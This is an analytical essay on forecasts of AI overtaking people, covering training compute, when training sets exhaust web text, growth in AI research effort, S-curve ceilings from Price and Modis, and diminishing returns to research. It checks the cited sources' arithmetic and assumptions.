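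A fairer comparison would therefore be between a machine's training and a person's learning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. By this measure machines have already passed people by a factor of about 500, but they have not learned everything a person learns.

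Moravec foresaw the split between training and use. He expected factories to train programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times more powerful than a robot's own, then copy the results into many robots. He allowed about half a century from 1998 for machines to match people at the hardest skills, such as social interaction and hand-eye coordination, and did not claim that they would do so as soon as the hardware became affordable.

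### When training sets reach the stock of human text

Text has a much clearer unit of measurement than brainpower. Language models learn from tokens, pieces of text that average about 0.8 English words, and all the text people have put on the web can be counted in tokens too. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, rewritten in 2024) estimates both how much text models are trained on and how much is on the web.

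They started with Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Each of these inputs is uncertain, so they simulated the range of possibilities and got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Two adjustments turn this raw total into an effective stock. Much web text is repetitive or poor, and Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it after removing duplicates. But a model can learn from the same text more than once, which they count as multiplying the stock by up to five. Keeping 20% and multiplying by three, for example, gives 306 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the 2024 version, gives an effective stock of about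 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The human line rises slowly. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the stock grows by between 0% and 10% a year. Training sets have grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010, and the largest held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. With the stock growing at 5%, the formula gives

ln(300 / 10) / (ln 2.4 − ln 1.05) = 3.40 / 0.83 = 4.1 years

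and a crossing in 2028. Their full model gives the same median year, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The tenfold gap between the low and high estimates of the stock is worth only 2.8 years.

The forecast has already changed once. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train a better model than hand-picked books and papers, which enlarged the stock of good text about fivefold. Training on the same text more than once added another factor of two to five. The combined increase is 10- to 25-fold, which delays exhaustion by three or four years at a slope difference of 0.83.

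### Where the text forecast stands in 2026

Developers of the largest models often don't report how much text they use, so computing power is the better gauge. To get the most from a given amount of training compute C, a developer should use about 20 tokens for each of the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers. Each parameter costs about six operations per token, so the ideal training set has

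D = √(20C / 6)

tokens. Putting in the 5 × 10^28 operations at which Villalobos and colleagues expect text to run out gives 410 trillion tokens, which matches their stock for 2028. Putting in the figure for Grok 4 gives 41 trillion, a tenth of the stock.

Because dataset size grows with the square root of compute, covering the remaining factor of ten takes 100 times as much compute. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so this would take 2.9 years from Grok 4's release in July 2025, again putting the crossing in 2028. Newer models may already have used more compute than Grok 4. On Epoch AI's higher estimate of 3.7-fold yearly growth in language datasets, the crossing would come in late 2026 or 2027. Developers can also bring it forward by training a smaller model on more text, which makes the model cheaper to run. Training with five times the usual number of tokens per parameter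 uses up the stock of text about a year earlier.

Researchers are already preparing for a shortage of training text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts web text growth at only 3% a year. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites statistics from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, that show roughly linear growth, which would mean the annual percentage increase keeps falling. The difference between the two is minor compared with a machine trend that more than doubles every year.

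The main hope is to learn more from the same text. In one experiment, *Pre-training under infinite compute* limited models to 200 million tokens but set no limit on computing. The best training method did as well as the standard method would with 5.17 times as much text. If a gain of that size carried over to the largest models, it would postpone the crossing by two years.

*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) tested a different method by training two models on 40 billion tokens each. The first went through 10 billion tokens of ordinary documents four times, and its progress slowed as new text ran out. The second was trained on documents with written-out reasoning added, which made them long enough to supply 40 billion tokens in a single pass, and it kept improving, especially at mathematics. Repeating text much beyond four passes brings little further improvement, a limit that *Rethinking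 Pre-pretraining* (2026) also takes as its starting point.

A training set of human text can never be larger than the stock it comes from, so "overtaking" is an odd word for this crossing. Where the lines meet, training sets have to grow more slowly or draw on something else. Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to find other sources, including text written by AI. Training on AI-written text has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answers. But models that train repeatedly on their own output can become more uniform and less realistic.

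Machines come closer to overtaking people in the amount of text produced each year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, or 144 trillion to 400 trillion words. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day that year, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is equal to between 9% and 25% of what everyone on the internet wrote. Most of the models' output went to individual users rather than onto the public web, and word count is a poor measure of a text's value.

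### Twenty-five-fold growth against 4%

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the boldest of these comparisons. They estimate that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by at most 4%. Once AI effort overtakes human effort, the total would grow at close to the AI rate. Each year, AI companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times more efficient. Multiplying these gives the 25-fold figure.

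Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which matches the hardware number. MacAskill and Moorhouse need the total in use rather than sales, but under steady growth both rise at the same rate.

The efficiency figure is less certain. In late 2022, using GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens. Within three years a slightly better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop, which is at least eightfold a year. But prices also fall because chips get cheaper, and that effect is already counted in the 2.5-fold growth in hardware. Dividing out the 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chips leaves 7.4 for efficiency and 18.5 for hardware and efficiency multiplied together.

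*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also gives a theoretical argument for the tenfold figure. Effective training compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power, grows about tenfold a year, and doubling it is supposed to halve the compute needed to run a model of a given ability. But one of the paper's footnotes derives a different rule, in which halving the compute needed to run a model takes four times the effective training compute. Under that rule, a tenfold increase in effective training compute reduces the compute needed to run a model by a factor of only √10, or about 3.2, and AI research effort grows about eightfold a year.

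MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25 is more likely to be too low than too high. Developers can use better training to make models smarter rather than cheaper, which may be worth more. Improvements made after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools, could triple the figure to 75.

### Five hundred times faster

The paper's headline claim is that AI research effort grows "more than 500x faster" than human research effort. According to a footnote, this comes from dividing AI's 2,400% growth (a 25-fold increase) by the 4% growth in human effort, which gives 600.

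The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on the choice of a year as the period. Over one month, 25-fold yearly growth comes to 31% and 4% yearly growth to 0.33%, so the ratio is 94. Over a decade it is about 200 trillion. The slopes on a logarithmic chart give the same ratio for any period:

ln 25 / ln 1.04 = 3.219 / 0.0392 = 82

AI effort doubles 82 times for every doubling of human effort. This ratio is still very large, but it is about a seventh of the headline figure.

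The distinction affects MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research effort would still grow far faster than before. Dividing 2,400% by 100 leaves growth of 24% a year, and the conclusion holds. But if the slope on the logarithmic scale is divided by 100, each doubling takes 100 times as long and growth falls to 3.3% a year. AI effort would then grow more slowly than human effort and never overtake it.

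### Working out the crossing date

Suppose that AI research effort today is a fraction f of human research effort. The two are equal after

t = ln(1/f) / (ln 25 − ln 1.04) = ln(1/f) / 3.18

years. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the illustration of 100,000 AI researchers beside about ten million human ones, so f is 1% and parity is 17 months away. If f is one in a million, parity is 4.3 years away. A thousandfold error in f moves the date by only 6.91 / 3.18, or 2.2 years.

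The same error delays the overtaking date much more when AI effort grows more slowly. If AI effort doubled every 18 months, a thousandfold error would delay the date by ten doublings, or 15 years, if the human line were flat, and by 16 years if it grew at 4% a year.

| Yearly growth of AI research effort | Ratio of percentages | Ratio of slopes | Effect of a thousandfold error in f |
|---|---|---|---|
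| 59% (doubling in 18 months) | 15 | 12 | 16 years |
| 5-fold (the paper's conservative case after parity) | 100 | 41 | 4.4 years |
| 8-fold (the footnote's rule) | 175 | 53 | 3.4 years |
| 25-fold (the paper's main figure) | 600 | 82 | 2.2 years |
| 75-fold (with later improvements) | 1,850 | 110 | 1.6 years |

There is also little warning when the line is steep. If f starts at one in a thousand and AI effort grows 25-fold a year, the total of human and AI effort rises by 6% in the first year, which people could easily mistake for strong growth in university research. The total rises by 60% in the second year and nearly tenfold in the third.

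MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and quite possible within one. They base this forecast on how quickly AI systems are gaining the abilities that research needs, and use the 25-fold rate mainly for what happens after systems have them. The forecast can't come from counting existing AI researchers and multiplying, because with 25-fold annual growth, a wait of ten years would mean that f is now about 10^-14, or less than a millionth of one person among ten million human researchers.

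### Can AI systems be counted as researchers?

The crossing formula measures human and AI research effort in the same unit, the equivalent human researcher. To convert AI systems into that unit, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that AI research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI systems running, and that the share of computing power devoted to research stays about the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the first assumption reasonable but admit there is room for disagreement.

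A critic can object that AI systems can't replace a researcher, however many there are, until they have certain abilities. If a project needs someone to choose a worthwhile question and none of the systems can, a million copies are no better than one. The fraction f is then zero for that work, and multiplying it by 25 leaves it at zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse can reply that they claim fast growth only from parity onwards, and that by the time systems have the missing abilities, companies will be able to run a great many of them. This reply defends the forecast of fast growth after parity, but doesn't establish when parity will come.

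Their chess example shows that headcount can be a poor unit of measurement. In 1999 Kasparov won a game against "the world", in which four strong players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people voted on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as a sign that making AI systems smarter can be worth more than running vastly more copies. That supports their view that 25 is too low if models keep getting smarter. It also means that 25 times as many copies of a mediocre model may add very little.

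AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, raises the opposite problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 150 million researcher-years, or 15 years of work by every researcher in the world. This figure overstates AlphaFold's contribution, though taken literally it would mean that AI passed human research effort some time ago. Nobody would have paid for that much work on protein measurements, and AlphaFold predicts shapes without the other details that experiments reveal. Because the labor a machine replaces can be far larger than the value of what it adds, the paper's definition is based on the contribution to research as a whole.

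The unit also leaves out physical work. The paper counts "remote" researchers, who can think, write and program but cannot handle a test tube, whereas many of the ten million people on the human line work in laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would hold back research, and one of their calculations allows for it by requiring ten times as much AI effort. They expect AI systems to design better experiments and people to move into carrying them out, with robots taking over later. At 25-fold growth, a tenfold allowance delays parity by less than nine months. But a fixed allowance assumes that the same amount of AI effort can always make up for a given amount of missing laboratory work. If every experiment still needs a person to carry it out, replacing each additional laboratory worker takes more AI effort than replacing the last, and no single factor converts one line into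 the other.

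## The view that every such curve levels off

A forecast of when machines will overtake people assumes that both lines stay straight until they meet. Price and others who study growth curves doubt that any line stays straight for long. They expect growth to follow a logistic curve and level off at a ceiling.

### Price's ceiling for science

Price made this argument about science in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). The numbers of scientists, journals and papers had doubled every 10 to 15 years for almost three centuries. In a review that June, The New York Review of Books reported that scientific workers already made up about 2% of the labor force and that research took a similar share of gross national product.

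Neither share can pass 100%. Science had grown 100,000-fold, and Price calculated that another hundredfold increase would require two scientists "for every man, woman, child, and dog". At his rate of doubling, that increase would take between 66 and 100 years. "Scientific doomsday is therefore less than a century distant," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*.

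Money would run out sooner. Price estimated that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the total number, while the cost of research grows as the square of the total. Tripling the number of good scientists therefore takes nine times as many scientists and 81 times as much money. If research starts at 2% of national product, its cost would rise to 162%. The review's figure is "more than double" the national product, which implies a starting share of about 2.5%.

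Two years later, in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, de Solla Price (1965) saw growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries falling further and further short of the old trend from about 1950. By his rule, the change from free to saturated growth takes about three doubling periods, whatever the ceiling. The "virtual breakdown" of growth would therefore come 30 to 45 years after 1950, between 1980 and 1995.

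The rule follows from the logistic curve, on which the ratio of growth achieved to growth remaining doubles in every doubling period. If the ratio is 1 to 8, the curve is at 11% of its ceiling. Three doubling periods later, the ratio is 1 to 1 and the curve is halfway up. But the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 6.3 doubling periods, or 63 to 95 years at Price's rate. A slowdown that began in 1950 could therefore last until sometime between 2013 and 2045.

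Price thought that growth near the ceiling might swing wildly instead of leveling off smoothly, or that conditions might change and a new curve might start from the old ceiling. He called the second outcome "escalation" and gave the founding of universities at the end of the Middle Ages as an example.

### How an S-curve leaves its exponential

A logistic curve with ceiling M, midpoint t₀ and steepness a has the formula

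X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Long before the midpoint, this is almost the same as the exponential

E(t) = M e^(a(t − t₀))

Dividing the first formula by the second gives

X / E = 1 / (1 + e^(a(t − t₀))) = 1 − p

where p is X/M, the share of the ceiling that the curve has reached. So a logistic curve at 10% of its ceiling stands at exactly 90% of the exponential it began as, and at the midpoint it stands at half. Its percentage growth rate falls in the same proportion. Growth that began at 5% a year is still 4.5% a year when the curve reaches 10% of its ceiling.

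On a logarithmic chart, a 10% shortfall lowers the line by only about a twentieth of the distance between one power of ten and the next. A growth process can therefore be a tenth of the way to its ceiling and still look straight.

### Modis on how much growth is left

The physicist Theodore Modis compiled the milestone list that Kurzweil used but draws the opposite conclusion from it. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that every natural exponential is the early part of an S-curve, and he estimates the remaining growth from the gap between the two curves. He thinks nobody could confuse them once the exponential is 15% above the S-curve, which happens when the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling. The ceiling is then 7.7 times the present level, which he rounds to 7.

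This is only a lower limit. If a trend shows no bend, it could be at 10% of its ceiling or at a millionth of it. To get an upper limit, Modis turns to what Kurzweil calls the "knee" of an exponential, the time when growth begins to transform society. Modis shows that an exponential has no knee, but he argues that a process below about 10% of its final size can't have a serious impact. He compares it to a tree seedling that rabbits can still eat. He supports this argument with three cases from *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), his earlier critique of Kurzweil.

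| Process | Share of ceiling at the "knee", 2006 version | 2012 version |
|---|---|---|
| Total US oil production to date | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors per Intel chip | 3% | about 12% |
| World population | 28% or 8%, depending on when the "explosion" began | 8% |
| Growth left after the knee | less than 100-fold | at most 14-fold |

The estimates changed considerably in six years. For transistors, Modis took the number of remaining doublings from forecasts by Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder. Five more doublings mean 32-fold growth, and three mean eightfold growth. Modis also constrained his 2012 curve to level off by the late 2020s. Because he built the ceiling for chips into the fit, the fit is no evidence for it.

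### Why the ceiling is hard to find early

The formula X/E = 1 − p shows how quickly a small error grows, such as when an analyst comparing the data with the original exponential misjudges the gap by five percentage points in either direction.

| True share of ceiling | True ceiling, as a multiple of today's level | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 10 to infinity |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 to 20 |
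| 25% | 4 | 3.3 to 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 1.25 to 1.43 |

The error hardly matters at the midpoint, but at 5% of the ceiling it can make the ceiling undetectable. The analyst also has to estimate the original exponential from early data, which are usually the least reliable. If the estimated early growth rate is 0.1 percentage points too high, the exponential will be 10% too high after a century, and steady growth will look like an S-curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling.

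US oil shows how long the uncertainty can last. Modis found that an exponential fits total production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic curve does. By 1951 production was about a fifth of the way to the ceiling, and a forecaster with 92 years of data still couldn't have chosen between the two curves.

World population is an even clearer case, because Modis fitted two curves to it. The one for the twentieth century levels off at about 9 billion people. The one for the whole period since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion around the year 2700, though he concedes that forecasts for that date are closer to fiction than to science. The second ceiling is nearly 200 times the first, far outside the 75% margin of error he gives. He says the longer curve has reached 23% of its ceiling, but the world's six billion people in 2000 were only 0.3% of 1.75 trillion. When a population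 is at 0.3% of its ceiling, the S-curve differs from an exponential by only 0.3%, so old population estimates can't reveal a ceiling that high.

### The slowdowns Modis cites

Some of Modis's evidence comes from trends that he thought had already begun to slow. A logistic curve fits US economic output about three times better than an exponential by the chi-square measure, which adds up the squared errors (1,112 against 3,250). A logistic curve can never fit worse, because an exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling, but an improvement this large suggests that growth had slowed. It is much weaker evidence for the height of the ceiling, which Modis estimated at about twice the output of 2013.

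Modis also looked at the time between versions of Microsoft Windows. He argues that when many small S-curves make up a large one, the small ones last longest in the middle and get shorter towards the end. Windows XP had gone the longest without a successor. Vista lasted 57% as long, and he expected Windows 7 to last 53% as long, so he concluded that the technology would be 69% to 80% exhausted by 2012. But Windows 10, released in 2015, went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP. By his own method, this means the midpoint had not yet come when he said it had passed.

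His forecast for AIDS did much better. He fitted a curve to US data up to 1988 and predicted that the disease's share of all deaths would level off at 2.3% in the 1990s. Figures for the next several years followed the curve closely. Epidemics suit the logistic curve because each infection needs both someone who has the disease and someone who doesn't, so the spread slows as fewer uninfected people remain. Computing has no comparable fixed population to limit its growth.

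### Huebner's declining innovation

In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, claimed that innovation per person had peaked in 1873. He took about 7,200 innovations from a reference history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. By 2005 the rate had fallen to about seven innovations per billion people a year, the same as in 1600, and he expected it to reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

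Huebner divides the number of innovations by population, so his figures measure the rate per person. About twelve times as many people were alive in 2005 as in 1600, so an equal rate per person means about twelve times as many innovations a year. His figures could show that each person contributes less, but they don't show that knowledge or technology is growing more slowly.

Kurzweil replied that the list was arbitrary and did not measure innovation. The futurist John Smart argued that much innovation now happens inside machines, where people hardly notice it. Historians may also need decades to recognize which inventions mattered, which would leave the latest ones out of the list. But writers of such lists usually favor the recent past, as the milestone charts suggest, and that bias would hide a decline. It is hard to tell which bias is larger without a second list compiled on different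 principles.

### When one S-curve follows another

In a comment printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but argues that paradigm shifts keep the total growing exponentially.

Stacked S-curves produce exponential growth only if each step is larger than the last by a constant factor. Suppose a new technology takes over every 20 years, with ten times the capacity of the last. Total capacity then grows tenfold every 20 years, or about 12% a year, for as long as the sequence lasts. If each technology adds the same amount as the last, growth is linear. If the steps get larger for a while and then smaller, they add up to one large S-curve.

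Modis points to cases where the whole stack of curves levelled off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Kurzweil points to computing, which has gone through five successive technologies. He objects that Modis chose the wrong measures. The number of internet users has to level off because the number of people is finite, and transistors per chip belong to only one of the five technologies.

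US oil later provided an example in Kurzweil's favor. On Modis's curve, total production was close to its ceiling and growing by less each year. But after 2010, companies more than doubled yearly output by fracturing shale rock. Nobody could have predicted this from the earlier production figures, because the increase came from a source that drillers had barely begun to use.

Kurzweil also believes in a final ceiling, set by the matter and energy needed to compute. He estimated in 2012 that computing per dollar could still improve "trillions fold", while Modis put the limit at 14-fold. The writer Vernor Vinge, who helped popularize the idea of the Singularity, asked a more useful question in his own comment on the chapter: how much computing power and software does a superhuman intelligence need, and will progress get that far? A ceiling prevents the Singularity only if it is below that level.

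### A three-wave model of AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fit stacked S-curves to the history of AI. Their main data are the running total of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They add one logistic curve for each of three waves:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here aᵢ is the number of systems a wave eventually adds, mᵢ is the year when it grows fastest, and wᵢ sets how long it lasts.

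| Wave | Systems it eventually adds | Year of fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 |
| Third (deep learning) | 1,665 | 2024 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the present wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough starts another. They therefore consider a singularity unlikely in the foreseeable future. They got nearly the same peak, late in 2024, from AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023.

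The data end before the forecast peak. In 2023, the third wave had reached about 42% of its estimated ceiling, so the fit depends on a bend that was still developing. The separate fits for universities, industry and collaborations between them also disagree with the fit for the total. Their third waves peak in 2017, 2022 and 2021 and add up to about 1,190 systems, compared with 1,665 in the fit for the total. Three curves that have all peaked by 2022 can't have a sum that peaks in 2024, unless systems from other sources make up the difference.

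Jin and colleagues also tried the log-periodic power law, which researchers use to describe financial bubbles and which speeds up towards a critical date instead of levelling off. It fit almost as well as the three waves, with an R² of 0.9995 against 0.9996. On the Akaike criterion, which penalizes extra parameters and where lower is better, it scored 168.9 against 168.6. That difference is too small to justify preferring either formula, so the data don't show that growth is about to level off. The ordinary exponential fit much worse, with an R² of 0.945, which rules out one steady growth rate since 1950.

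The three waves could even support Kurzweil. The second was four times the size of the first and the third was 26 times the size of the second, so the size of the waves has grown faster than exponential growth requires. But three waves are too few to establish a pattern, and people who list notable systems may include more of the recent ones.

Since 2024, AI systems have become much more capable, and the computing power of AI chips sold has kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. This is evidence against 2024 being the peak of AI progress in general, but it doesn't refute the curve, which is based on the number of systems rather than what they can do. On that curve, the yearly number of new notable systems in late 2026 would be only about 7% below its peak, a drop too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. By 2030 it would be about a third below the peak, which should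 be visible.

In the same paper, Jin and colleagues fitted S-curves to internet users up to 2020 and to transistors in graphics chips up to 2022. Both curves approach their ceilings only after 2035. Modis had placed both slowdowns earlier. He declared the internet rush over in 2005, with a ceiling of 33% of people outside the United States and the European Union for the next decade, and expected transistor counts to level off by the late 2020s.

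### What became of Price's plateau

Scientific output has not yet levelled off as Price predicted. In *Is More Science Really Less Science?*, Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025) estimate that scientists now publish more than 3.5 million papers a year in science, technology, mathematics and medicine, not counting those in predatory journals, which print papers for a fee with little checking. They find that output is still growing exponentially. Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim had found the same in an article excerpted by Digital Scholarship.

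Baker and colleagues think Price overlooked the growth of universities. About 40% of the world's young people were in higher education by 2020, up from 0.2% in 1900. The money for teaching them also paid for buildings, salaries and laboratories used in research. Scientists also began to work together across borders, and papers with authors in more than one country rose from 2% of the total in 1980 to 26% in 2020. This looks like what Price called escalation, with higher education raising the limit on science's growth as science approached it.

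His defenders still have some good arguments. He dated the breakdown only for the most developed countries, and in 1965 he expected growth in developing countries to keep the world total on its old course. Baker and colleagues' numbers for countries and journals fit this quite well.

| Year | Countries publishing papers | Mainstream journals | Yearly growth in journals since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
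| 1900 | 26 | 92 | – |
| 1950 | 36 | 486 | 3.4% |
| 1980 | 162 | 3,902 | 7.2% |
| 2010 | 206 | 8,337 | 2.6% |
| 2020 | 220 | about 9,500 | 1.3% |

Growth in the number of journals has slowed sharply since 1980. This supports Price less than it seems to, because a journal can print more papers each year, and the count depends on which journals the database accepts.

The physicist David Goodstein also used journals to defend Price. Price's line, extended to 2000, gives a million journals, but *The Big Crunch* (Goodstein, 1994) put the actual number at 40,000. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because Price's chart counted every journal ever founded, including those that had closed. In 1965 Price suggested that growth of 7% a year might combine a birth rate of 17% with a death rate of 10%. At those rates, the number ever founded is 17/7 (about 2.4) times the number still publishing.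 A million founded would then mean about 410,000 still publishing, which is about ten times Goodstein's figure.

Evidence from individual fields is mixed. In *Revisiting De Solla Price*, Teli and Dutta (2020) collected 214 growth patterns from 198 studies of the literature on particular subjects. They found that 35% were exponential, 15% logistic and 31% irregular. They count both the exponential and logistic cases as support for Price, who predicted that growth would be exponential at first and then level off, but only the logistic cases show the levelling off.

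His arithmetic about resources also holds, because no country can employ more scientists than it has people. "Less than a century" from 1963 runs to 2063. At the 4.1% yearly growth that Bornmann and colleagues estimate, the literature grew about tenfold between 1963 and 2020, which is one of the two orders of magnitude he thought impossible. His timing for the richest countries was wrong if output is the test.

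More recent critics accept that scientists publish more every year but say that truly new ideas are getting rarer. Baker and colleagues see this claim as a new form of Price's crisis and reject it, arguing that larger universities and wider collaboration have increased the capacity for discovery.

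## The view that exponential effort buys only steady gains

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that knowledge grows far more slowly than the scientific literature, so that exponentially growing effort yields important discoveries only at a steady rate. Economists have found something similar for technology, and the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to make the same argument about machines.

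Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two meanings of "steady" growth. Rescher means growth by equal amounts every year (linear growth), while the economists mostly mean growth by equal percentages (exponential growth).

### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

Under Rescher's law, knowledge K rises with the logarithm of the volume of information I:

K = c · log I

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher (1928—)* states that exponentially growing information produces only linear growth in knowledge. If information grows by a fixed fraction g each year, knowledge grows by a constant amount each year, c · log(1 + g).

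The table applies the law to a literature that starts at a million papers and grows by 4.1% a year, the rate Bornmann and colleagues estimate. Logarithms are to base 10, and c is 1.

| Papers | Years from the start | Knowledge | Papers needed for the latest unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 6 | – |
| 10 million | 57 | 7 | 9 million |
| 100 million | 115 | 8 | 90 million |
| 1 billion | 172 | 9 | 900 million |

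In the third column, only the gains from one entry to the next are meaningful, because counting pages instead of papers, at ten pages per paper, would raise every entry by one.

Rescher first inferred the law from history. According to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studied research priorities at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rescher observed in 1978 that the number of first-rate discoveries rose linearly while resources rose exponentially. The number of discoveries therefore grew with the logarithm of resources. But somebody has to decide which discoveries are first-rate, so the method has the same weakness as a chart of milestones.

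In his later book *Epistemetrics*, Rescher calls the principle "Gibbon's Law of Logarithmic Returns", after the historian Edward Gibbon. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that the significance of new information depends on its size relative to what people already have. If a field has 100 equally long papers, the next one adds about 1%, and if it has 10,000, the next one adds 0.01%. If K is knowledge, I is information and c is a constant, then dK = c · dI/I, so knowledge grows with the logarithm of information.

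He also measures knowledge by the depth of its classification. If every heading in a library catalogue has ten subheadings, three levels can hold 1,000 entries and six levels can hold a million. The number of levels therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of entries.

Some of his other arguments, as the review reports them, imply that knowledge grows with the square root of information rather than its logarithm. He holds that doubling knowledge takes four times as much information, and that n concepts can form n² pairs. Doubling knowledge from 6 to 12 in the table would take a trillion papers under the logarithmic law, but only four million under a square-root law. Knowledge would also still grow exponentially under a square-root law. If the literature grew at 4.1% a year, knowledge would grow at 2.0% a year and double every 35 years.

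Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the total. The logarithmic law held for mature fields, but a square-root relation fitted their early phases better. The ratio of effort to results also fluctuated widely over time. When he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, returns were constant or even increasing, so the choice of what to count can reverse the result.

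The reviewer mainly objects that Rescher's idea of knowledge keeps changing. Sometimes it means well-organized information, sometimes high-quality information and sometimes adequate understanding, and the reviewer suspects the meaning shifts to suit each law. Rescher also treats frequent citation as a sign of importance, although authors may cite a person at length because they consider him a charlatan. A new theory can also simplify a subject, so that deeper knowledge needs a shallower classification.

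### Why the cheap problems matter

Cotton-Barratt arrived at logarithmic returns from a theoretical model before he knew of Rescher's work. When a field has many separate problems, their costs can differ by several orders of magnitude, and people tend to solve the cheap ones first. Suppose a field has 50 problems that cost $1,000 each, 50 that cost $10,000 and 50 that cost $100,000. Solving the first 50 costs $50,000, solving 100 costs $550,000 in total, and solving all 150 costs $5.55 million. Each further 50 solutions cost ten times as much as the previous 50.

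He gives new drugs as an example. US regulators have approved roughly the same number each year, so the running total has grown in close to a straight line, even though spending on research has grown exponentially. He adds that the loss of easy targets may not fully explain this.

He also shows how to calculate what progress costs. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in spending buys 0.6 months of healthy life. At that rate, spending doubles in 23 years, and the doubling buys about 14 months.

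The model allows for faster returns when a field is new and slower ones when it is nearly exhausted. It also offers a reason why chips improve exponentially while drug approvals don't. A breakthrough in chipmaking usually cuts the cost by some percentage, so two that each halve it leave a quarter of the original cost, and a steady supply produces exponential improvement. Each new drug adds one to the total, so a steady supply of breakthroughs produces linear growth.

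### Research productivity

The economist Charles Jones worked with Nicholas Bloom and two other colleagues on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which appeared in 2020. They defined research productivity as

research productivity = percentage growth of output per year / number of researchers

For the whole economy, output here means total factor productivity, or how much a country produces from a given amount of labor and capital. The effective number of researchers is estimated as research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers.

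In the United States, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth rate of total factor productivity had fallen by nearly half. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 41. It halved every 13 years on average, so the country would have to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

They found the same pattern behind Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By the time of their study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

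Their result for health is similar. According to an essay published by the OECD, they measured effort by the number of scientific articles or clinical trials, and improvement by years of life saved. A constant amount of research brought smaller and smaller improvements. The essay also cites evidence that progress in US agriculture has slowed on measures broader than crop yields, and that climate and pests can't easily explain the slowdown.

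These results are strong evidence that a given percentage gain takes more effort than it used to, but they don't show that output grows linearly. Forty years of Moore's law is 20 doublings, or a millionfold increase in transistors per chip. The last doubling added roughly half a million times as many transistors as the first, with about 18 times as many researchers. Each researcher therefore became tens of thousands of times more productive in transistors added, even though productivity measured in doublings fell by a factor of 18.

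For most economic questions, equal percentages make more sense as a unit than equal amounts, because a fixed sum of money matters less to a rich country than to a poor one. But Bloom and Jones's findings support Rescher only if one takes the logarithm of the output they measure.

### A measure of knowledge in bits

In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024), Kang, Fu and colleagues tried to measure knowledge directly. They used 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020, with 1.76 billion citations between them, and 7.6 million US patents from 1976 to 2020. For each year, they built the citation network and calculated its knowledge quantification index (KQI).

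Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The index is the entropy of the papers when each stands alone, minus the entropy that remains once citations organize them into a structure. Kang and colleagues treat the difference as knowledge because it is the uncertainty that the structure removes.

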